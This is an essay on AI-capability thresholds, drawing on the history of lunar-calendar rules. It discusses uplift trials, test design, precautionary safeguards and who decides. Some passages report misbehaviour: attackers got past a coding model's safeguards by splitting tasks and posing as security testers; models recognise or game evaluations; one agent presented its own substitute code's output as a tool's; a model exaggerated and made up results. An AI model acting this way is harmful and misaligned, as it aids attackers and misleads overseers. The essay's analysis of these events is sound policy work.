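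All of this assumes that the witnesses make their mistakes independently. If they stand together expecting the crescent and one points at a bright streak of haze, the others may see it too. Suppose that a shared illusion misleads everybody on 10% of evenings without a visible crescent, and that individual mistakes make up the rest of the 15%. Two agreeing witnesses then raise the chance from 5% to only about 25%, instead of 60%, so the second witness adds almost nothing. Questioning witnesses separately, as the Jewish court did, can show whether their stories match, but it can't correct an illusion they shared.

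### Ways of observing an AI ability

In AI, the closest equivalent of a trained crescent-watcher is an expert red-teamer, a specialist who tries to get dangerous help from a model and judges how useful it would be to an attacker. Red-teamers can follow up on unexpected answers, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow. But an expert may fill gaps in the model's advice without noticing, and so overrate how much it would help someone without that expertise.

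For checking a calendar, Caldwell and Laney care about what "objective, seasoned observers at an excellent site" could just see, rather than what an average person could see from an average place. In a test of an AI threshold for novices, novices have to do the work, but someone skilled in using AI should show them how to get the most from the model, as a determined attacker would eventually learn to do.

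An uplift trial compares people who have the model with similar people who don't. Anthropic ran one for Claude Opus 4 and described it in the model's system card (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. The difference is large even for such small groups, but a good plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out.

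*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing them up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also scored higher than experts on three of the four sets with expert scores available.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from genetic material, and the judges didn't know who had used AI. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

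AI helped a great deal on written tests but, on the main measure, not at all in the laboratory. This is a good reason to prefer trials of the work itself, since an attacker needs practical skill as well as correct answers. But the laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other, and a trial of this size would usually have missed even a doubling of the success rate. By a rough calculation, detecting a doubling reliably would take more than 300 people in each group.

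The AI group did better, however, on four of the five individual tasks. It succeeded at growing cells 69% of the time, compared with 55% for the comparison group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When Active Site pooled the tasks, its best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small hindrance and more than a doubling. A company whose threshold was "twice as often" could not have used the trial to determine whether its models had reached it.

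### Felt and measured speed-up

Companies can also ask their staff what a model can do, as Anthropic did in a survey about Claude Opus 4.6. Employees use the model for real work every day, so they may notice abilities that no test covers, but they are less reliable judges of how much faster the model makes them.

METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon estimates, measured this directly. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for, so that each programmer's work with AI could be compared with their own work without it.

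Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

When sixteen programmers all feel faster, their impressions aren't independent. They used similar tools and had read the same enthusiastic reports, and watching a program write code is pleasant. Experts in economics and machine learning, who never worked on the tasks, expected an even larger benefit than the programmers did. Shared expectation makes the programmers' agreement weaker evidence, as it does for the moon watchers on the hillside.

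The models in this trial are now very old, so the slowdown is weak evidence about programming in late 2026. METR began a second trial in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), it reported that programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero.

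METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, so some stayed out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and these were likely the tasks where it helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI.

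Trials will become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because they need a comparison group that works without it and fewer people will be willing to do so. Crescent-watchers don't have this problem, because looking for the moon one month doesn't make people unwilling to look the next. If the threshold is a doubling of the pace of research, the trial may become hardest to run at about the time its result matters most.

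### Abilities nobody listed

Some observations come from real-world use rather than tests. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' security analyses, criminals and groups linked to states are using AI in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one example. In September 2025 the company noticed that a group, which it judged to be backed by the Chinese state, was using its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and reported that the attackers got into a small number of their targets.

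Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks at the time, so no formula in it could have detected this. A compute limit would also have missed it, because the group got its results by splitting an attack into innocent-looking pieces and telling the model it was doing security testing. Somebody had to look at what users were doing. The same observation also revealed the limits of the model, which often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up results.

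A real attack is also much better evidence of harm than a test score, because it involves actual defences and attackers with their own skills, and a threshold defined by harm depends on both. Similarly, an observer on a hill looks for the crescent through that night's dust and haze, which a visibility criterion can only average over.

Direct observation provides evidence only when the harm occurs or afterwards, and only to those in a position to watch. Anthropic could see the campaign because the attackers used its servers, but a developer that lets people download a model can't see what they do with it. The number of reported incidents therefore depends on how closely companies look, just as the number of reported crescent sightings depends on how many people go outside to look.

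### How observers miss an ability

An AI model can do more than a particular group of people get it to do. In the computer-based biology study, models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them, because the novices didn't ask for help in the right way or didn't recognise a good answer. Attackers may have the same trouble at first, but they have longer to learn, and somebody can write instructions for the others.

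Tools and computing time matter as much as the wording of a request. Bengio and colleagues report large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science when models use more computing power before they answer. Testers who give a model too little time to work may therefore report that it can't do something it could do with more. They should say which tools and how much computing power they allowed, just as a crescent-watcher says whether he used binoculars, so that others can judge whether the test's limits caused a failure.

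Trials of people are also slow. Active Site's participants worked from June to August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, by which time developers had released stronger models. METR estimates that the length of software task the best models can handle doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would have more than doubled between the start of the trial and the publication of its results. Nobody knows whether the models' help with laboratory work improved as quickly. A failed search for the crescent goes out of date just as fast, but observers can look again the next day, whereas repeating the laboratory trial would mean recruiting another 150 people.

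The last problem, which has no equivalent in moon sighting, is that models increasingly recognise tests. Bengio and colleagues add that models exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that uses a loophole to get the score without doing the task can look more capable than it is. A model that recognises a test may instead perform worse than it could, or refuse what it would do elsewhere, so testers see less of its capability than its users will.

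Running more tests helps much less when the tests can miss an ability for the same reason. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having some dangerous ability, and each test detects the ability 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 15% of the time. If three independent tests find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 1%. But suppose half of each test's misses, or 10% of cases where the model has the ability, have a shared cause, such as the model recognising all three as tests. The chance then falls only to about 14%. A fourth test of the same kind could miss the ability for the same reason, so testers would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as records of what the model does for ordinary users.

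## Combining the methods and setting a default

Many Muslim authorities wait for someone to report seeing the crescent, but reject the report if calculation shows that nobody could have seen it. They also have a default rule for evenings when they have no good evidence. An AI company needs both a way to combine evidence and a default rule, because its tests often leave it unsure whether a model has reached a threshold.

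### Calculation as a veto

Under the mixed rule, calculation can stop a month from starting but can't start one. Al-Subki, the fourteenth-century judge in Damascus, rejected impossible sightings on this basis. *Between the Eye and the Horizon*, an article for users of a crescent-visibility app, gives a blunter version from al-Qalyubi, a Shafi'i jurist who died in 1659. He passed on a ruling that if definitive calculation shows the crescent can't be seen, even the testimony of upright witnesses doesn't count. He added that nobody may fast on the strength of it, and that to oppose this was mere stubbornness. (The article also lists al-Subki among jurists who went further and let calculation start a month in limited cases, such as an astronomer's own fast under an overcast sky.)

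The veto sets *p* to zero in the earlier formula for the value of witnesses, where *p* is the prior probability that the crescent is visible. The formula then gives zero no matter how many witnesses agree.

Ibn Taymiyya, who died in 1328, took the opposing view. He held that nobody may act on a calculator's prediction of whether the moon will be seen, and that Muslims had always agreed on this. He complained of judges who turned away upright witnesses because of an "ignorant, lying calculator". People who share his view also worry that worship will come to depend on specialists and their instruments.

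The usual reply is that a witness's report can be rejected if the sighting was impossible, for example because the moon set before the sun. A forecast that few people will find a thin, low crescent is a poor reason to reject someone who reports seeing it. Ibn al-Jawzi, a twelfth-century scholar, wrote that if a group of trustworthy people all reported a camel passing through the eye of a needle, their trustworthiness would count for nothing. Rejecting an impossible report doesn't imply that the witness lied, since they may have been mistaken.

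The article also cites Ibn Taymiyya as support, because he wrote that a judge might privately rely on calculation when accepting or rejecting testimony. This is a generous reading. He seems to be describing what some judges did in secret, and on the previous page he forbids acting on a calculator's statement that the moon will not be seen.

The distinction is sound, but its boundary is unclear. The article treats seven degrees between moon and sun as a physical limit below which no lit crescent exists, yet it also reports that cameras have recorded crescents at about four degrees. The estimates it lists for the limit run from 6.4 to 7.7 degrees. A judge can safely reject a reported sighting if the moon set before the sun, but if he rejects one because the separation was only 6.9 degrees, he is relying on a record of what people have managed to see so far.

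Governments and religious organisations mix the methods in other ways. According to Hashim and colleagues, Brunei requires a local sighting for the main religious months and calculates the rest. Nahdlatul Ulama, a large Indonesian Muslim organisation, uses the regional visibility criterion but waits for a sighting at the start and end of Ramadan.

A veto also works only if people apply it. In 2022 Malaysia accepted the sighting from Labuan, although by Singapore's figures the moon fell short of the minimum that the four countries had agreed. The sun had set about three quarters of an hour earlier in Labuan than in Singapore, so the moon was even closer to the sun there. If the countries had treated the minimum as a veto, Malaysia would have had to reject the report.

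### The thirtieth day

The thirty-day rule is the default when there is no acceptable report that evening. Doubt counts as "no" for one day, and then the new month begins even without a report.

This keeps errors small. Suppose cloud makes people start a month a day late. If the true month has 30 days, the next crescent appears on the evening of their 29th, and their next month starts on the correct day. If it has 29 days, they stay one day late until the end of the next 30-day month. An error of starting a day early corrects itself in the same way at the end of the next 29-day month.

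The correction works only if the sky is sometimes clear. If cloud hid every crescent, every month would have 30 days, and the calendar would fall behind by 0.47 days a month, or nearly two days after four months.

A lunar month ends after thirty days even if nobody sees the new crescent, but no such limit corrects an AI company that misses a threshold crossing. The error lasts until somebody tests the model again or an attacker demonstrates the ability, unless the threshold comes with a deadline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had one for testing. The company would run its full set of tests once a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested, which meant a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after training. It aimed to finish the tests within about a month.

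The policy also had a default for inconclusive results. Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. This default brought in the new safeguards at once, whereas the calendar's default extends the old month by a day. The difference makes sense because waiting a day removes the doubt about the month but may not reduce the doubt about a model. The nearest Islamic precedent for Anthropic's default is Ibn Umar's precautionary fast after a cloudy evening.

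### Cheap tests and alert levels

Calculation as a veto works like what AI companies call a rule-out test, which can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it is above it. For example, a model that fails basic questions about viruses won't be much help to someone making a virus, but a model may answer them all and still not be much help.

The company runs cheap tests of this kind first. If a model passes them, it has reached an alert level below the threshold, and the company starts slower and more expensive studies. If those leave real doubt about whether the model has reached the threshold, the company applies the safeguards as a precaution.

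Anthropic's policy had an alert level for automated research, which a model reached when it could do, on its own, a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model below that level was clearly not about to replace a researcher, so it needed no further testing. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would begin testing for the full threshold, and it aimed to have stronger security nearly ready by then.

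Google DeepMind sets alert levels in its early-warning evaluations. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyberattacks. The company concluded that the model had not reached the capability threshold itself, but it began testing more often and sped up work on safeguards. Later that year, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

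The alert has to come early enough for the deeper study to finish before the threshold is reached. In the earlier example, the threshold is a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. If the study takes six months, the alert should be set at about 22 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about 14 hours if it doubles every four.

Rule-out tests for AI also become less useful as models improve, whereas an astronomer can use the same geometry to reject an impossible sighting in any century. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model was low. The tests didn't show that the risk was high, either.

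### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use CBRN weapons. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below that threshold but had improved on the relevant tests. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to put ASL-3 safeguards on its next top model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected to have to improve them in use.

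That model was Claude Opus 4. The table compares some of its results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) with the limits the company used to interpret them.

| Test | Limit | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uplift trial, planning a biological weapon | Up to 2.8 times the comparison group's score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% |
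| Long virology task 2 | As for task 1 | 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 questions |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, like the previous model |

These results don't agree. The uplift trial's result was below the limit for acceptable risk, but Anthropic thought it close enough that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3. The trial could hardly have settled the matter, because both groups' average scores, 63% and 25%, have margins of 13 points either way. Taken at face value, these margins allow a ratio from about 1.3 to 6.3, which covers both limits. Every participant also made critical errors.

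The model passed the threshold for ruling in ASL-3 on one virology task, but did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions. Biosecurity experts who questioned it over three days saw substantially more risk in some steps of acquiring a weapon, but they also saw mistakes that would have caused many attackers to fail.

Anthropic released the model under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action", although it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold. It was still testing the model and said it might return to the weaker safeguards. The ASL-3 safeguards included separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, rewards for outsiders who find ways to bypass this blocking, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, to make the model harder to steal.

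Difficulty in testing did not automatically trigger the precaution. Participants using Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, scored only 1.7 times as high as the comparison group in the uplift trial, and Anthropic left the model under ASL-2. The company also ruled out that Opus 4 had reached the next threshold, which concerned help to state weapons programmes.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

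Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run programs and carry out long tasks. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help novices enough to count as High capability in biology, but it treated the model as High anyway. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that OpenAI had never done so before.

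OpenAI's reason was that its earlier models were already on the verge of High and each new one was slightly better. No single improvement looked large enough to matter, but together they might have carried a model over the threshold. This is a sensible answer to the problem of comparing each model only with the one before.

The new evidence was modest. An outside analysis, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, found that the model performed much like o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on the company's tests of dangerous capabilities. It did better where the work depended on finding and combining sources. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search. It answered four, while o3 had averaged 1.5. But the model failed to run a biological design tool, wrote substitute programs, and presented their output as the tool's. Seven experts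 who each spent three to five hours with the model thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months.

OpenAI soon repeated the precaution in *GPT-5*, using nearly the same words. By December 2025 it was planning as though every new model might reach High in cybersecurity too, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' best score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

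### Astra, August 2026

The next case ended in a definite finding. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest level, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

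OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it could act on its own. It also planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Precaution was much more burdensome this time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered. A separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was part of the reason for these measures, so doubt about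 Astra doesn't fully explain them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never paused any development over safety until then.

On 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model met the Critical threshold. Doubts about biology have lasted much longer, probably because a test attack on a computer system gives a clear result quickly, while a laboratory trial takes months.

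### How much doubt is enough

"Cannot rule out" could mean a chance of 2% or of 40%, and the companies didn't say which. To decide consistently, a company needs a cut-off. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *F* the cost of declaring a crossing falsely, and *M* the cost of missing a real one. Applying the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and not applying them has an expected cost of *pM*. Applying them is therefore the better choice when

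*p > F / (F + M)*

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the company should act when the probability that the threshold has been reached is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the company should act at 10%, and if a miss is 99 times as bad, at 1%.

This can mean applying safeguards even when no test finds the dangerous ability. In the earlier example, three tests with a shared weakness found nothing, yet the chance that the model had the ability was still about 14%. A company that considered a miss nine times worse than a false alarm should have applied the safeguards.

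Both *F* and *M* depend on the safeguards. *M* counts only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. If they would prevent only half the harm, the cut-off rises from 10% to 18%. Expensive safeguards also raise the cut-off. If *F* triples while *M* stays the same, it rises from 10% to 25%. Anthropic found the cost of ASL-3 reasonable, but a company that has to stop training, as OpenAI did, will want more evidence unless the possible harm is also much greater.

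The same reasoning gives a second explanation for the Shafi'i rule that one witness is enough to begin Ramadan but two must agree to end it. The rule favours fasting at both ends of the month because an extra day of fasting does little harm, while missing a day of Ramadan is a failure of duty.

### Who sets the costs

The company making the decision bears most of *F*, through delayed research and lost sales. Its customers bear some of it too, such as biologists whose legitimate questions the filters block. *M* falls mainly on strangers. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad for the world as a false alarm, but the company would bear only a tenth of the harm from a miss. If it acted in its own interest, it would wait until the probability reached 53%.

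People outside the company have the opposite bias. Someone who doesn't use the model but would suffer from an attack can treat *F* as zero, so any doubt is enough for them to treat the threshold as reached.

Separating the two judgements would help. A legislature or regulator could set the ratio of *M* to *F* for each kind of harm, and the people who run the tests could estimate *p*. Companies already make the first judgement without stating it. Anthropic's limits of 2.8 and 5 in the uplift trial imply some view of how much extra risk is worth accepting, but the company attributed them only to its "threat analysis". It keeps some test limits secret because they are sensitive. The ratio of *M* to *F* would not help an attacker, so it could be public.

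### Precaution without an end

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its 2025 policy that there might be a "substantial period" when it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty had produced "a weak external case" for action.

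A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same, but the company has learned something about the model only in the first case. If it treats every new model as over the threshold, people can no longer tell from its announcements which models are dangerous.

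This objection goes too far as an argument against precaution. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop better filters. Waiting for proof would have delayed those filters without making the evidence any clearer. The objection is stronger against leaving the question open indefinitely.

News reports add to the confusion by overstating what companies have found. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, reported OpenAI's precaution under a headline that presented the ability as established. On 18 August 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk, although the company was still writing "may" that day. A legislator who checks the documents will find that the matters these reports present as settled were still open.

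A deadline would deal with part of this. When a company applies safeguards as a precaution, it could name a date, say 90 days later, by which it will publish either a determination or its estimate of *p* with the evidence. If it publishes neither, the model would count as having reached the threshold for every purpose, including any duty to inform a government. People accept a 30-day limit on the lunar month because they know the new moon will have arrived by then, but a model does not gain an ability because 90 days have passed, so a determination by default would add no evidence about the model. It would settle what the company has to do and give a company that believes its model is harmless a reason to pay for tests that could show it.

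## Who makes the declaration and whom it binds

Around the end of the first century, two witnesses told the Jewish court at Yavneh that they had seen the new crescent on the evening when the 30th day of the month began. The next evening, when it should have been higher and brighter, nobody saw it. Rabban Gamaliel, who headed the court, accepted the witnesses' testimony and began the new month on the 30th day.

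Posen Library's translation, *Mishnah Rosh Hashanah*, describes the quarrel that followed. Rabbi Dosa called the witnesses liars, comparing them to people who testify that a woman has given birth when her belly is still swollen the next day. Rabbi Joshua agreed with him. The new month was Tishrei, so the ruling also fixed the Day of Atonement, when Jews may not travel or carry money. Joshua's count put the Day of Atonement one day later than Gamaliel's. Gamaliel ordered Joshua to appear before him on that later day, carrying his staff and his money.

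Two colleagues advised the distressed Joshua. Rabbi Akiva quoted Leviticus on the festivals "which you shall proclaim" and took this to mean that the court's proclamation makes the day a festival, even if the date is wrong. Dosa, who still thought the witnesses were lying, said that anyone who questioned this court would have to question every court since Moses. Joshua went to Yavneh, where Gamaliel stood up, kissed him on the head, and called him his teacher in wisdom and his student in accepting the decision.

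Joshua and Dosa were probably right about the moon. It moves about twelve degrees further from the sun in a day, so a crescent visible one evening is much easier to see the next, unless cloud hides it. Gamaliel had also accepted witnesses who said they saw the old moon in the morning and the new one that same evening. Their claim is even less plausible, because the moon is invisible to the naked eye within about seven degrees of the sun on either side, and it takes more than a day to cross that range.

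Gamaliel knew some astronomy. Hadran's *Rosh Hashanah 25*, a translation of the Talmud's discussion, recounts that people once thought they saw the crescent through cloud on the 29th, and the court wanted to declare the month. Gamaliel stopped it because, by his family's tradition, the moon takes at least 29 and a half days, two thirds of an hour and 73 parts to renew itself, which is exactly the interval of the molad. He then gave a grand eulogy for a colleague's mother. Eulogies are forbidden on the first of the month, so everyone who heard it knew that the court had not declared the month.

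### A date that holds even if it is wrong

In the Talmud's version, Akiva goes further and says the court's date stands even if the judges made an honest mistake, were misled by false witnesses, or chose the wrong day on purpose. Maimonides, in *Kiddush HaChodesh Chapter 2* of his code of Jewish law, lists compulsion in place of deliberate error. He adds that someone who knows the court was wrong must still keep its date. If the judges and the whole people see the crescent, but the court doesn't say "sanctified" before the 30th day ends, that day still belongs to the old month.

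So the declaration starts the month, and a sighting is only a reason for making it. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Sanctification of the Months* describes the month as an act of man rather than a natural phenomenon.

This creates a difficulty for the fixed calendar, since no court declares the months any more. Maimonides thought that the Jews living in the land of Israel still fixed them, and that everyone else's arithmetic only showed which days they had fixed. If no Jews lived there, the arithmetic would have no force. Nachmanides, writing in the thirteenth century, thought that Hillel, the patriarch whom tradition credits with the calendar, had sanctified all future months in advance. Yeshivat Har Etzion mentions the objection that people revised the calendar after Hillel's time. Much like Hillel in Nachmanides's account, a legislature that writes a compute limit into law makes every later determination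 in advance, and the fixed formula gets its authority from the body that adopted it.

In practice Gamaliel's power had limits. According to another passage of the Talmud, the sages removed him from office for a time after he humiliated Joshua again, and they counted the earlier humiliation among their grievances.

### How far a ruler's decision reaches

Islamic law has a similar maxim, that a ruler's or judge's decision settles a dispute. Some jurists accept one witness to the new crescent, and others require two. If the authority accepts one, people who would have required two should fast with everyone else.

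This authority is narrower than Gamaliel's. According to New Lines Magazine, al-Subki agreed with other jurists that people should disobey a ruler who starts the month by calculation without a sighting. A ruler could decide whether a sighting had occurred but couldn't replace sighting with another method. Al-Subki also objected that calculation makes everyone depend on a few experts, whereas anyone can look for the crescent or count thirty days. People who can check the evidence themselves are better able to notice when a ruler has exceeded his authority.

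The maxim leaves open whom a decision binds. The main text on this is the hadith of Kurayb, which Zainal and colleagues cite as the basis for Singapore's right to set its own dates. Kurayb was in Syria when people there saw the Ramadan crescent on a Friday night. When he returned to Medina at the end of the month, Ibn Abbas, a cousin of Muhammad, told him that people in Medina had seen it on Saturday night and would keep fasting until they saw the next crescent or completed thirty days. Kurayb asked whether the sighting by Mu'awiya, who ruled Syria, was enough. Ibn Abbas said it wasn't, and that Muhammad had commanded this.

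He didn't say exactly what Muhammad had commanded. He may have meant that each region follows its own sighting, or only that one traveller's word can't end Ramadan. Hashim and colleagues describe how jurists disagree. The leading Hanafi and Hanbali view is that a sighting anywhere binds everyone, so if one country correctly fasts for 30 days and another for 29, people in the second have to make up a day. Malikis mostly agree but exclude extremely distant countries. Most Shafi'is apply a sighting only to nearby places, and one modern manual puts the limit at 133 kilometres.

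Governments now mostly use their borders instead. In 2022 Malaysia applied the sighting from Labuan to the whole country, though Kuala Lumpur is about 1,500 kilometres away. Muslims in Singapore, which a short causeway joins to the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, fasted for another day. The difference arose because each authority's decision applies only within its own borders, not because of distance or astronomy. Hashim and colleagues call the area a decision covers *wilayah al-hukmi*, or legal jurisdiction.

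Singapore's guidance on travellers separates the public date from a person's own obligation. Someone who has already fasted for thirty days and arrives in a country that is still fasting must not fast a thirty-first day, but shouldn't eat in public either. A resident must follow Singapore's date, even if people in neighbouring countries have seen the crescent.

### Ramadan and Eid in 2026

In Saudi Arabia, teams of observers report to the Supreme Court, which announces the month. On the evening of Tuesday 17 February 2026, it announced that Ramadan would begin the next day. An astronomy academy in Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates, and Oman's moon-sighting committee had both said that nobody would see the crescent until Wednesday (DW, 2026). Conjunction had come little more than three hours before sunset in Mecca, so anyone who reported a crescent that evening was mistaken.

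The court's announcement was binding only in Saudi Arabia. According to Middle East Eye's *Saudi announces Ramadan Wednesday, most others start day later* (2026), the Emirates, Qatar and the Palestinian authorities also began Ramadan on Wednesday, while Egypt, Turkey, Jordan, Syria and Oman began on Thursday. The New Arab's *Why do Muslims start Ramadan on different days* (2026) cites the fact that some Sunni countries no longer followed the Saudi announcement as evidence of a shift in religious authority. Nobody can order these countries to follow it, so Saudi influence over their dates depends on whether they trust the court's evidence.

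Indonesia has two rival authorities. The government decides at an official session, the *isbat*, which the religious affairs minister leads and which members of parliament, representatives of the Supreme Court and foreign diplomats attend (Republika, 2026). On 19 March 2026 the session considered whether Ramadan had ended. The moon was at most 3.13 degrees high and 6.10 degrees from the sun anywhere in Indonesia, according to Antara's *Indonesia sets Eid al-Fitr 2026 for March 21* (2026). The regional criterion requires a height of at least 3 degrees and a distance from the sun of at least 6.4 degrees. The moon was too close to the sun to meet it, so the government added a thirtieth day to Ramadan.

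Muhammadiyah, one of Indonesia's largest Muslim organisations, had already told its members to celebrate a day before the government's date. Its calendar treats the whole world as one zone. According to VOI's *Muhammadiyah Set Idulfitri 1 Syawal 1447 H Fall on March 20, 2026* (2026), the month begins everywhere if, somewhere on earth before midnight Universal Time, the moon at sunset is at least 5 degrees high and at least 8 degrees from the sun. On 19 March the moon met these conditions in several places, including Mecca. Muhammadiyah's thresholds are stricter than the government's, but its date came earlier because a moon that meets them in Mecca also starts the month in Jakarta.

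Singapore's Mufti announces dates that experts have calculated. Ahmad Zohri Mutammim, a scholar who used to publish such calculations in a Malay newspaper, made clear that the month officially started only when the Mufti announced it.

| Authority | How it decides | Ramadan began | Eid al-Fitr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saudi Supreme Court | Reports of sightings | Wednesday 18 February | Friday 20 March |
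| Muhammadiyah | Calculation for the whole world | Wednesday 18 February | Friday 20 March |
| Indonesian government | Official session, regional criterion and local sighting | Thursday 19 February | Saturday 21 March |
| Mufti of Singapore | Calculation for Singapore | Thursday 19 February | Saturday 21 March |

The Saudi date for Eid comes from LatestLY's *Eid 2026 Moon Sighting in Saudi Arabia Final Update* (2026), Muhammadiyah's date for Ramadan comes from The Vibes' *Indonesia's Muhammadiyah sets start of Ramadan 1447H on 18 February 2026* (2025), and Singapore's date comes from Muis. The split in Indonesia may continue. Republika's *Kalender Hijriah Global Tunggal Muhammadiyah Tetapkan 1 Ramadhan 1448 H* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Muhammadiyah set the start of the next Ramadan for 8 February 2027, while the government was still waiting for its session.

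Brunei and Malaysia also celebrated on 21 March. VOI's *MABIMS State Meets to Set Eid al-Fitr 21 March 2026* (2026) reports that an Indonesian official credited the common date to the criterion the four countries share. This is only part of the explanation, because they had the same criterion in 2022 but split when three governments accepted sightings that fell short of it. In 2026 no government accepted such a sighting. Hashim and colleagues interviewed eleven officials and experts from the region and concluded that the remaining obstacles to a common calendar were mainly legal and administrative. The interviewee from Brunei said his country first agreed to treat the region as a single zone, then withdrew because this conflicted with the hadiths on sighting and with the Sultan's directives.

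### Who decides inside the companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide whether their own models have reached a threshold. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, then decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's own safety and compliance councils do the review.

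Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made the final decision. The company rewrote the policy in 2026 but still makes its own determinations. In April Anthropic gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The Trust can now request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve or reject the reviewers the company selects, but it can't declare that a model has reached a threshold.

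The company bears most of the burden of finding its model over a threshold, and the people who decide work for it and often own shares in it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes asking of any definition who wrote it, who gains from a particular answer, who certifies the answer, who can check it from outside and who may revise it. A company's interest in the answer makes its definition less suitable as a public standard, though it doesn't make the company wrong. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote the threshold, decided that the literal wording didn't count, and then revised the wording.

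In a smaller example, Anthropic published a list of its own lapses in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk. That may be true, and few companies publish such lists, but readers had only the company's word for it.

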